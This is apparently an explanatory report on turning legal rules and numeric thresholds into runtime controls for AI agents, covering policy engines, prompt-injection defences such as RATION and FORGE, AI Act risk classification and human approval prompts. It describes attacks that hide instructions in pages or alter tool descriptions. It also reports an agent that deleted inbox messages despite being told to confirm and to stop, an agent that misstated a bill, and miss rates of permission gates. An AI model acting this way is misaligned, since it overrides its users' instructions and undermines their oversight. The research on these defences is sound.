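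Kaptein and colleagues leave the cutoffs between passing, steering and blocking to each organisation. They suggest that compliance officers start from templates and fill in values such as the maximum number of steps. This saves programming, but the officers still have to know what the values should be.

A framework can also state the condition for approval in words rather than as a number. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes an email agent instructed to ask for approval "after email is generated". A language model checks the agent's log to determine whether the condition is met. This avoids a numeric cutoff for that step, but the result depends on how the model interprets the log. Elsewhere, the framework provides for approval thresholds and leaves their values to whoever configures the system.

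### Where the numbers come from

The only figure in the table below that comes from EU law is a date. The trust score reflects an agent's past behaviour, but Microsoft chose the weights and penalties used to calculate it.

| Tool or example | Number | What it controls | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAL pipeline | Gender ratio of at least 0.8 | Whether training may continue | US employment guidelines from 1978 |
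| OSCAL pipeline | Age ratio above 0.50 | Whether training may continue | Researchers' setting, with no stated source; customers set their own |
| Procurement agent | €5,000 | Whether a person must approve a purchase | Illustrative customer setting |
| Microsoft's toolkit | An agent's trust score, from 0 to 1000 | The agent's tier and permissions | Past behaviour, with a starting score, weights and penalties set by the vendor |
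| Microsoft's toolkit | Tier boundaries, such as 500 or 400 for "standard" | What the agent may generally do | Vendor default, which differs between documents |
| Microsoft's toolkit | 700, 600 or 400 | Whether the agent may send email | Vendor's suggestions, from which the customer chooses |
| Microsoft's toolkit | 100 tool calls a minute | Whether the monitor suspends the agent | Value in the vendor's tutorial, which the customer can change |
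| VeriWeave Govern | 0.76 | Whether the engine accepts a piece of evidence | Developers' setting in a study on synthetic data |
| VeriWeave Govern | 2 December 2027 | When rules for Annex III systems start to apply | Law: Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| Kyvvu engine | Cutoffs for steering and blocking | Whether an action goes ahead | Customer setting |
| Three-Pillar framework | Approval thresholds | Whether a person must approve an action | Customer setting |

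## Experiments on translating rules and applying thresholds

Before an employer relies on a coded rule, it needs to know whether the rule matches the law and whether enforcing it prevents harm. Researchers have studied the first question by giving the same legal text to several people or language models and comparing the rules they wrote. They have studied the second by running agents with and without the rules.

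### One speed limit and 52 programs

A speed limit should be one of the easiest laws to automate because the law already contains the number. Speeding is also a strict liability offence, so the driver is liable whatever the reason. As Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains, a program would then seem to need only the driver's speed and the limit.

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested how 52 programmers would turn a speed limit into code. A sensor recorded a car's speed on an hour-long commute, and each programmer independently wrote a program to issue mock tickets from the same data. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that Hartzog and Conti presented the work at Stanford Law School in April 2013.

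The programmers had to settle questions that a police officer with a speed gun rarely faces. *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), an Ars Technica report, quotes the team on one of them, whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence or a run of such readings is a single offence. If a sensor takes one reading a second and the driver speeds for ten minutes, counting each reading produces 600 tickets, while counting each run produces one.

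One group of programmers worked from a specification that had passed a legal review. Their results varied less but still varied. The experiment had no answer key, so Shay and colleagues could measure only how far the 52 programs agreed with one another, not whether they interpreted the law correctly.

The same question affects any limit on an agent's violations. If the job-screening agent misreads a date format and wrongly rejects 200 applicants, an employer could record one violation or 200. The limit means little until the employer has decided how to count them.

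### Three coders and the Copyright Act

Legal training doesn't remove the disagreement. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia, who had already worked together on coding legislation, spent two weeks turning sections of the country's Copyright Act into code. They used Turnip, a language for writing legal rules as if-then statements that can mark an action as obligatory, permitted or prohibited. A coder first defines terms, such as "is a person", and then builds rules from them.

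In the first week, the assistants coded four exceptions to copyright infringement without talking to each other. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on the main terms, then separately coded three other sections. The researchers compared the files before and after a clean-up that made names, tenses and structure consistent. For each pair of coders, they divided the number of shared items by the average number of items in the two files.

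| Stage | Shared terms | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, original files | 4% | 0% |
| Week 1, after clean-up | 40% | 17% |
| Week 2, original files | 58% | 1% |
| Week 2, after clean-up | 85% | 39% |

The measure exaggerates the disagreement because it compares wording. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, and a computer will reach the same conclusions either way. Some differences went beyond style, though. One assistant treated "research or study" as a single term, while another split it into many finer ones. With only three coders, and different sections each week, the experiment can't establish how much the two-hour meeting helped.

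The researchers distinguished valid code, which follows the conventions of the language, from legally aligned code, which matches the meaning a court would give the statute. They gave no final verdict on alignment because, they said, only courts can settle what an Australian statute means. *ICAIL 2021*, a blog post about the study, disputes this, noting that people apply laws long before any court interprets them and arguing that a reading nobody contests is authoritative enough. That argument works for a rule such as the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match, but it helps less with "acceptable" residual risk, which has no settled reading.

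### How a vague standard became a poverty line

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) studied a US bankruptcy provision that combines clear rules with a vague standard. The provision lists debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy, including child support, alimony and debts from fraud. Student loans are also on the list, unless repaying them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents.

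Fifteen teams had up to five hours to build a web tool that asks people about their debts and predicts how the provision applies to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. All the teams could use the internet.

Escher and colleagues tested the clear part by inventing debtors with various combinations of debts and checking each tool's advice. Courts consider each debt separately, so someone with both child support and a student loan needs an answer about each. Only two of the 15 tools did this correctly, one from each type of team. Several computer scientists believed that people could escape a fraud debt by enrolling as students, and built this into their tools. The law students generally understood the provision, but their written outlines often didn't explain what should happen to someone with several debts, so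 their partners guessed.

Escher and colleagues compared the tools' handling of "undue hardship" with the two standards that US courts use. Under the more common one, courts consider, among other things, whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. None of the nine computer science teams recognised "undue hardship" as legally ambiguous. Six just asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out.

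All six mixed teams recognised the ambiguity, and five resolved it by making the courts' standards stricter and more precise. Many of the law students replaced the "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, a published income figure (for example, $30,000 for a household of four), though courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. The sixth law student refused to let software interpret the phrase and had the tool refer users to a lawyer.

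The law students' use of the poverty line is the clearest experimental example of turning a legal phrase into a numeric cutoff. The poverty line has no basis in the bankruptcy provision, but the students chose it because it was precise enough to code, and their choice made the law harsher. The 0.8 threshold in the OSCAL control for credit data similarly comes from US hiring guidelines.

The participants were students or recent graduates working for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long development times. The experiment still casts doubt on the common advice to add a lawyer to the team. In the mixed team that got the structure right, the law student learned how the program worked and wrote the final instructions almost as code. Few of the other law students took much part in testing. Most participants were willing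 to put their tools on a legal advice website.

### Language models that extract rules

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) used language models for much of the translation. Its pipeline splits a document into paragraphs and looks for duties and prohibitions. A model turns each duty or prohibition into a structured record of who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. One model call then checks the record for faults, and another repairs them. The software merges duplicates, and a model decides whether each rule is testable, meaning an objective check could pass or fail it.

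They ran the pipeline on Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, parts of NIST's framework, the privacy rule under the US health law HIPAA, and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI. Processing the AI Act articles took about an hour and cost $3.50. They estimate that an experienced person would need four to seven hours to write the same number of rules.

| Document | Rules after merging | Testable rules | Rules testable from inputs and outputs |
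|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33% | 0 |
| NIST framework (parts) | 117 | 44% | 7 |
| HIPAA privacy rule | 77 | 86% | 31 |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75% | 7 |

Only about 17 of the AI Act's 51 rules were testable, and a tester couldn't check any of them from the system's inputs and outputs. The evidence would have to come from sources such as logs, settings or documents. These articles cover risk management, human oversight and accuracy, the duties that an employer would most like its policy engine to enforce. The result depends on how a language model classified the rules' testability, but it fits the wording of the articles, which mostly require a provider to set up a process.

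Datla and colleagues count a translation as faithful if it resembles one by human annotators. For the AI Act, the pipeline found an average of 11 of the 20 passages in which people had found rules. The content of its rules scored only 0.24 for similarity to the human versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Missed passages probably lower that score. If each one counts as zero, the passages the pipeline did find would average about 0.44. These scores are hard to reconcile with Datla and colleagues' claim that the generated rules closely match strong human baselines.

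The human versions are also an imperfect standard. Annotators agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule (0.83, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), but less on which hazard the rule addressed (0.64) and who had to follow it (0.63).

Errors can also enter when the software merges rules. Article 10(5) of the Act sets conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. The pipeline extracted one rule requiring providers to verify and document that other data would not be enough, and another requiring their processing records to state why they needed the sensitive data. It then merged the two, which Datla and colleagues present as a success because both express "one obligation". But a provider could meet the first rule by doing the check and documenting it in a technical report, and still break the second by leaving the reason out of its processing records.

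The paper also reports that the pipeline drops qualifiers and blurs the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". Its format may not capture limits involving time or probability, which runtime thresholds often need.

In a separate test, Datla and colleagues turned three of the HIPAA rules into filters on an assistant's answers and gave it 60 prompts. The filters reduced the share of answers that broke a rule from 34% to 5%. Nearly all the violations came from prompts that disguised a forbidden request or combined several requests. However, another language model checked each answer for violations by comparing it with the rule's coded description. The test therefore shows that the filters enforced the rules as coded. If a rule had lost an exception in translation, the judge model would have applied the same faulty version.

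### A guarantee that depends on the policy

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a similarity score. Their software FORGE checks each proposed action against a policy written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule denies any action that sends data outside the organisation, depends on untrusted input and carries a secret. FORGE also tracks which earlier messages and files may have influenced an action, so it can follow a secret through several steps. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with attacks, FORGE was about as secure as a stricter method that controls information flows and let agents complete substantially more tasks.

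A user can write the policy in ordinary language and have FORGE translate it into Datalog, but the guarantee covers only what happens after translation. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the facts supplied to FORGE are accurate and that the policy "faithfully represents the user's intended behavior", which may differ from what the law requires. The guarantee also doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy allows.

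As in Microsoft's engine, missing information can let an action through. Datalog treats anything it can't derive from the known facts as false, so the wording of a rule matters. Suppose one employer writes "deny a rejection if the CV is marked unreadable" and another writes "deny a rejection unless the CV is marked readable". FORGE would enforce either rule exactly as written. The rules give the same result when the CV is marked one way or the other, but if nobody has marked it, the first employer's agent may send the rejection and the second employer's agent can't.

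### Assigning AI Act risk levels

Other researchers have tested whether software can decide which risk tier a system belongs to. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, created 339 short scenarios describing AI systems, each with an intended use, input data and a field of activity. They turned the Act's categories into flowcharts, then instructed a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to write scenarios for each risk level. They used the requested level as the correct answer, so a classification counts as faithful if it matches that level.

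The benchmark was also tested on Mistral Small 3.2, a smaller model that could search the text of the Act. Recall is the share of a level's scenarios that the model correctly assigned to that level. Precision is the share of its answers for that level that were correct, and the F1 score combines the two.

| Risk level | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
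| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems. It labelled about 145 systems limited-risk, but about 71 of those belonged in other categories, including at least 50 that were minimal-risk. Davvetas and colleagues blame the Act, which explicitly defines prohibited and high-risk uses but not limited-risk or minimal-risk ones.

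Their definitions may have added to the confusion. They base limited risk on Article 50, which contains the transparency duties, and on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems and so can't help to separate limited from minimal risk. One of the two logical formulas they use to summarise the Act allows a system on the market if and only if it is high-risk and meets every obligation. Taken literally, that would ban spam filters. The slip had no effect on the scores, but it shows how easily a formula can depart from the law, even when the people writing it understand the law.

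An employer would worry more about the roughly ten high-risk systems that the model missed. Such a mistake could lead a provider to skip the risk management and oversight duties, and it might then never set a runtime threshold. Davvetas and colleagues present the test as a demonstration with a simple set-up, and a stronger model would probably do better. A higher score would still only show agreement with labels that come from another language model's instructions. Davvetas and colleagues call for legal experts to validate the scenarios, some of which are borderline. For example, a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters could count as either high-risk or prohibited.

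### RATION and cutoffs from past behaviour

The most complete enforcement test is of a system that sets cutoffs from an agent's past behaviour and uses no legal categories. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, describe it in *RATION*. Their main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent will read.

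RATION draws up a separate policy for each task before the agent starts. A language model reads the user's request and extracts any explicit limits, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails. It also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. From earlier runs in that category, RATION takes a list of permitted tools and three cutoffs:

- the total number of tool calls;
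- the number of calls that change data or contact someone outside;
- the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

Each cutoff is the 95th percentile of the earlier runs, so no more than about 5% of them exceeded it. If there are fewer than 20 earlier runs, the cutoff is the highest value observed.

While the agent works, software without a language model checks every call. It blocks a call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed one of the three cutoffs, the software holds it and asks the agent to consider whether the user's request needs the call. The software then raises that cutoff by 50%.

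Suppose the job-screening agent's cutoff is 12 tool calls per application. RATION would question the thirteenth call and raise the cutoff to 18. If the agent continued, RATION would question the nineteenth call and raise the cutoff to 27. After five interventions, it would be about 91. An agent can therefore always continue after being questioned, as long as it breaks none of the fixed rules. Du and colleagues designed this procedure for tests without human users, and they expect a deployed system to ask the user instead.

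That would regularly raise questions even without any attacks. If new runs resemble the old ones, about 5% will exceed each cutoff, so between 5% and 15% will exceed at least one of the three. An employer with 40,000 applications would have to answer questions about 2,000 to 6,000 of them. A higher percentile would reduce the number, and Du and colleagues leave the choice of percentile to the organisation.

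They compared RATION with 13 other defences on four collections of simulated tasks. The earlier runs came from the same collections, but Du and colleagues never set a cutoff using the requests on which they tested it. The arrows show the change from an unprotected agent to one with RATION:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
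|---|---|---|---|
| DTap (GPT-5.4) | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn (GPT-4.1) | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo (GPT-4.1) | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB (GPT-4.1) | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION only slightly reduced the useful work agents completed. The largest drop, five percentage points on AgentDyn, is well within the margin of error of about 12 points. By contrast, a defence that fixes a short list of tools in advance cut the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but agents using it completed only 27.3% of their tasks under attack.

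The DTap result is the most informative because it comes from testing the newer model against the hardest attacks. Du and colleagues used the older GPT-4.1 on AgentDyn and AgentDojo because attacks on an unprotected GPT-5.4 almost never succeeded there. The near-perfect scores on those two benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how much RATION would add to a current model.

### How much the cutoffs contributed

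RATION combines several controls. Du and colleagues switched them on one at a time in experiments on AgentDyn and the part of DTap that covers telecom customer service.

| Controls in use | Telecom: successful attacks | Telecom: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 80.6% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| User's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 79.3% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
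| Plus user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 78.5% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Plus list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 77.0% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus cutoffs from past runs | 6.4% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

On the telecom tasks, the cutoffs from past runs stopped no additional attacks. On AgentDyn, they accounted for 4.5 of the 52.3 percentage points by which the attack success rate fell, and task completion under attack dropped by about six points. Most of the protection came from rules that an ordinary policy engine could enforce without a risk score. Some of those rules contain numbers, such as a limit of two emails, but those numbers came from the user's request.

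When Du and colleagues moved the cutoffs from the 95th percentile to the 80th or to the maximum, the rate of successful attacks changed by less than half a percentage point on both benchmarks. This makes choosing a percentile easier, but it also suggests that the cutoffs contributed little to preventing attacks.

The cutoffs may be more useful against accidents than against attacks. In one test without an attacker, a web address that the user had named returned an error. Unprotected agents then did something unsafe, such as probing addresses that the user hadn't mentioned, in 83.3% of runs, compared with none when RATION was used. In a similar test with a different error, the rate fell from 11.1% to zero. Du and colleagues credit the control of accumulated risk for these results, but in these tests they didn't measure the effect of the cutoffs separately from that of the other rules.

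In another test, attackers adapted to RATION by trying many variations and learning from the results. The strongest variation raised the attack success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to 15.7%. The successful attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions cut the rate to 1.2%. In one case, the agent looked up a bill of $75.89 and told the customer it was $80.00. Every tool call was correct, so a rule about tool calls could not detect the error.

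A very similar failure can occur in recruitment. A wrongful rejection takes the same tool calls and roughly the same number of tokens as a justified one. If the agent marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, all of RATION's counts will look normal, because they measure how active the agent is. Du and colleagues don't claim that the counts measure legal harm, and they suggest that organisations add quantities for their own field. An employer would first have to find a count that rises when the agent discriminates.

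Past behaviour is also a poor guide to what is lawful. "Benign" runs in these tests are runs without an attack, whether or not the agent's decisions were right. If an agent discriminated in past runs, those runs would still be used to set the new cutoffs. Requests that fit no category get the most lenient treatment, with every tool allowed and the highest cutoffs from any category, although an employer might want the most caution with unfamiliar tasks.

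### Risk scores without measurements

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a score that does include discrimination. Their software, RiskGate, allows an action only if

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε

S(x) is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, and ε is a safety margin. U(x) is the uncertainty that arises when the agent's behaviour drifts. SB(x) reflects bias, which RiskGate estimates by comparing outcomes for one group of people with outcomes for everyone else. RG(x) covers actions that look harmless individually but not as a series, such as five transfers of $4,800 to the same account.

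Marín and Chaudhary trace two attacks through the equations by hand and compare the design with published lists of agent failures, but they leave quantitative tests to later work. They say RiskGate favors false alarms over missed problems. Yet when it adjusts its own cutoffs, it applies a penalty of 2 for a false positive and 1 for a false negative. If those terms have their usual meaning, it would learn to avoid false alarms even if that meant missing more problems. A test on real cases would quickly show which error the system favors.

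RiskGate's terms would also need a common scale for their sum to be meaningful, and nobody has yet compared that sum with how often violations actually occur. RATION avoids the problem by not combining its three counts into a score. Existing calibration measurements cover VeriWeave's evidence score and language models' estimates of their own accuracy, but not the probability that an agent's action breaks a law.

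The amount of data needed for such a measurement depends on the score. To check to within five percentage points that actions scored 0.7 are violations 70% of the time, an employer would need about 320 labelled actions with scores close to 0.7 (at 95% confidence). The cutoff based on the costs of review and harm was much lower, at about 0.3%, and checking a score that low to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 11,500 labelled actions.

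## What happens when the threshold calls a person

Few employers have thousands of labelled actions to check a risk score against, so many will rely on people to catch its mistakes. The usual way to put Article 14 of the AI Act into code is a rule that holds any action above a cutoff until someone approves it. This guarantees that a person answers a prompt, but Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can override or stop it, understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation.

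A policy engine can block an agent from sending a rejection until a recruiter clicks "approve", but it can't check whether the recruiter understood why the agent rejected the applicant.

A pause for human approval works only if the policy engine enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

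### How many reviews one person can do

Suppose a company runs 40 agents that each take 200 actions a day, and 2% of those 8,000 actions score above the cutoff and are held for review. At three minutes per review, one person would need eight hours without a break to review the 160 held actions.

One reviewer couldn't actually keep up with this, because held actions don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and review times vary randomly around three minutes, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

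wait = 3 minutes × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the day the reviewer spends on reviews. At 80% the average wait is 12 minutes, at 95% it is 57 minutes, and at 100% the backlog keeps growing. To keep the wait at 12 minutes, the company could hold only 128 actions a day, or 1.6% of the total.

Halving the cutoff can far more than double the review queue if most actions have low scores. If the share of actions above a cutoff falls exponentially as the cutoff rises, and 2% score above 0.6, then about 14% score above 0.3. The company would have to review about 1,130 actions a day, which would take seven people.

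A company with one reviewer will be tempted to set the cutoff by how many cases that person can review in a day. That cutoff implies a monetary value for the harm of a wrongful rejection. Suppose a review costs €5 and catches 80% of wrongful rejections. Holding only rejections with more than a 5% chance of being wrongful then makes sense if each wrongful rejection does €125 of harm. An employer that believes the harm is €2,000 should hold far more rejections for review, but it would need more recruiters.

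### Experiments on reviewers' judgement

The experiment closest to the job-screening agent comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

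Some professionals decided alone. Others saw recommendations from "fair" software, which ignored gender and nationality, or from "generic" software, which used both and favoured men and Germans. Without software, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair software removed their gender bias but not their nationality bias. With the generic software, they disfavoured women and Italians. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory recommendations as the fair ones.

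Gaudeul and colleagues had warned participants that relying on the generic software could lead them to discriminate. The awareness that Article 14 requires may therefore not be enough. However, the experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether the warning helped a little.

Even when the software's output clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they didn't find automation bias, the tendency to follow it blindly. A recruiter can thus reject much of an agent's advice and still adopt its biases. In follow-up interviews, participants said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions were right and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. The Commission's own summary of the research, EU Policy Lab (2025),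 describes human oversight alone as insufficient to prevent discrimination.

Other experiments have found much heavier reliance. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites one in which people chose candidates from each group at equal rates without AI, but chose a race-biased AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when they saw its recommendations. Reliance evidently varies widely with the task and how the software presents its advice, so an employer can't assume a catch rate for its own recruiters.

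The reviewer's decision also depends on what the approval prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send it. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so a prompt that shows only the last step looks harmless.

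Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The fullest display restates the user's original instruction and summarises the combined effect of the agent's steps.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
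| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more information. The summary's further gain over the full log could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from a reduction of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the full log.

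These results probably overstate how well reviewers would do at work, because half of the requests were unsafe and people who keep finding problems stay alert. At work, nearly every request may be safe, and wrong refusals then become the larger nuisance. If 2 of the 160 daily actions were unsafe, a reviewer who performed as the volunteers did with the summary would stop one or two of those and about 22 harmless ones.

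Yan tested people without a software background, the group most likely to supervise everyday agents. The 113 participants watched a simulated assistant take 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. They may have allowed some of the rest deliberately, since 30 of 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

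Another group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked them, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who approved everything, but felt just as much in control. (Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.)

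The lowest catch rate comes from the AI company Anthropic, which tested auto mode in its programming agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a language model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research firm replaced one routine permission prompt per session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

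People caught only six commands that auto mode missed. Having them review every command alongside auto mode would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. Some of the decline over a session may also reflect which testers got that far, because those who click through quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

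### Approval habits in usage records

Experiments can measure judgement because the researchers know which requests were unsafe. Usage records show what people click in ordinary use, but they rarely show whether the click was right. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if 98% of requests are harmless, even a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. The 3% that users reject could include every dangerous request or none of them.

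In the same records, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything it shows them. They may read plans more closely than other requests, or they may just disagree with plans more often, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), weaknesses in user review contributed to the problems described in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do. The reports cover only cases where something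 went wrong, so they don't measure how often auto-approval causes problems.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The additional interruptions could also mean that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

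Watching an agent and stepping in when needed works well for programming, where a developer can test the code and undo a bad change. It works much less well for rejection emails. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, and gives an email to a customer as an example. Sending a rejection, the job-screening agent's most important action, therefore belongs to a small class of actions that a person can't undo by stepping in afterwards.

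An employer should also be careful about setting its cutoff from approval records. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If recruiters approve 99% of held rejections because they have stopped reading them, the employer might wrongly conclude that the cutoff is too strict and raise it.

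### Whether every action needs approval

One reason to check each action is that a series of allowed actions can cause harm. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, gives the example of an agent that can steal data by combining separate permissions to read, export and delete it. According to the post, a review before deployment can't satisfy Article 14, because the article requires oversight while the system is in use. It proposes that every consequential action get a recorded decision to allow it, deny it or send it to a person.

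It also proposes giving each risk score a margin of error. Two actions might both score 0.4, but the first could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45 and the second anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85. With a cutoff of 0.6, an engine that uses only the score allows both, but a cautious employer would hold the second for review.

In the comments, Remy Wehrung objects that a company should first have to justify giving an agent those three permissions together. He adds that checking everything leads to "a form of computational pre-clearance". Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post and promotes an open-source tool for such checks, replies that software would score every action but people would see only the riskiest few. Neither wants a person to approve everything, so they disagree less than they seem to.

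Kaptein and colleagues argue that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". A large fleet of agents makes more requests than people can examine, and reviewers under time pressure start approving them without scrutiny. The path may also already contain a violation by the time anyone sees the request. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) considers it impossible for people to approve every autonomous action, and expects so many prompts to make them less safe.

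Kaptein and colleagues may even concede too much, because the letter of Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. An employer whose recruiters can't read the requests they approve would struggle to show effective oversight. The article also doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The legislators wrote such a rule for biometric matches and could have extended it to recruitment.

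Anthropic also opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety. It has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, and Kyvvu, the company behind Kaptein and colleagues' policy engine, has one in selling an alternative to constant approval. Still, the experiments support their main point. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action let through about 40% of what they should have questioned, after only 18 prompts.

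### Fewer and better-chosen reviews

The obvious remedy is to ask people less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the engine blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For the job-screening agent, the engine could block any email containing medical information, allow interview reminders and hold doubtful rejections for a person to review.

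However, asking people less often doesn't by itself make them more careful. In a third group in Yan's study, a language model approved eight routine actions and left participants to decide the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% for people who saw all 18 prompts. The sessions were short, so fewer prompts might still help over a full working day.

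Every filter also misses some of what it should catch. Claude Code's auto mode runs a quick check, then a second check on anything the first one flags. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the quick check alone flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The second check cuts this to 0.4%, but raises the share of unwanted actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

For the company with 8,000 actions a day, nearly all harmless, the quick check would produce about 680 false alarms, which would take 34 hours to review. Both steps together would produce about 32, which one person could review in just over an hour and a half. However, they would miss more than twice as many unwanted actions as the quick check alone.

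The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because auto mode didn't check some file edits. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, but when it first described the feature, it advised against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. None of these tests involved hiring decisions, and their miss rates may not apply there because a discriminatory rejection doesn't resemble a dangerous command.

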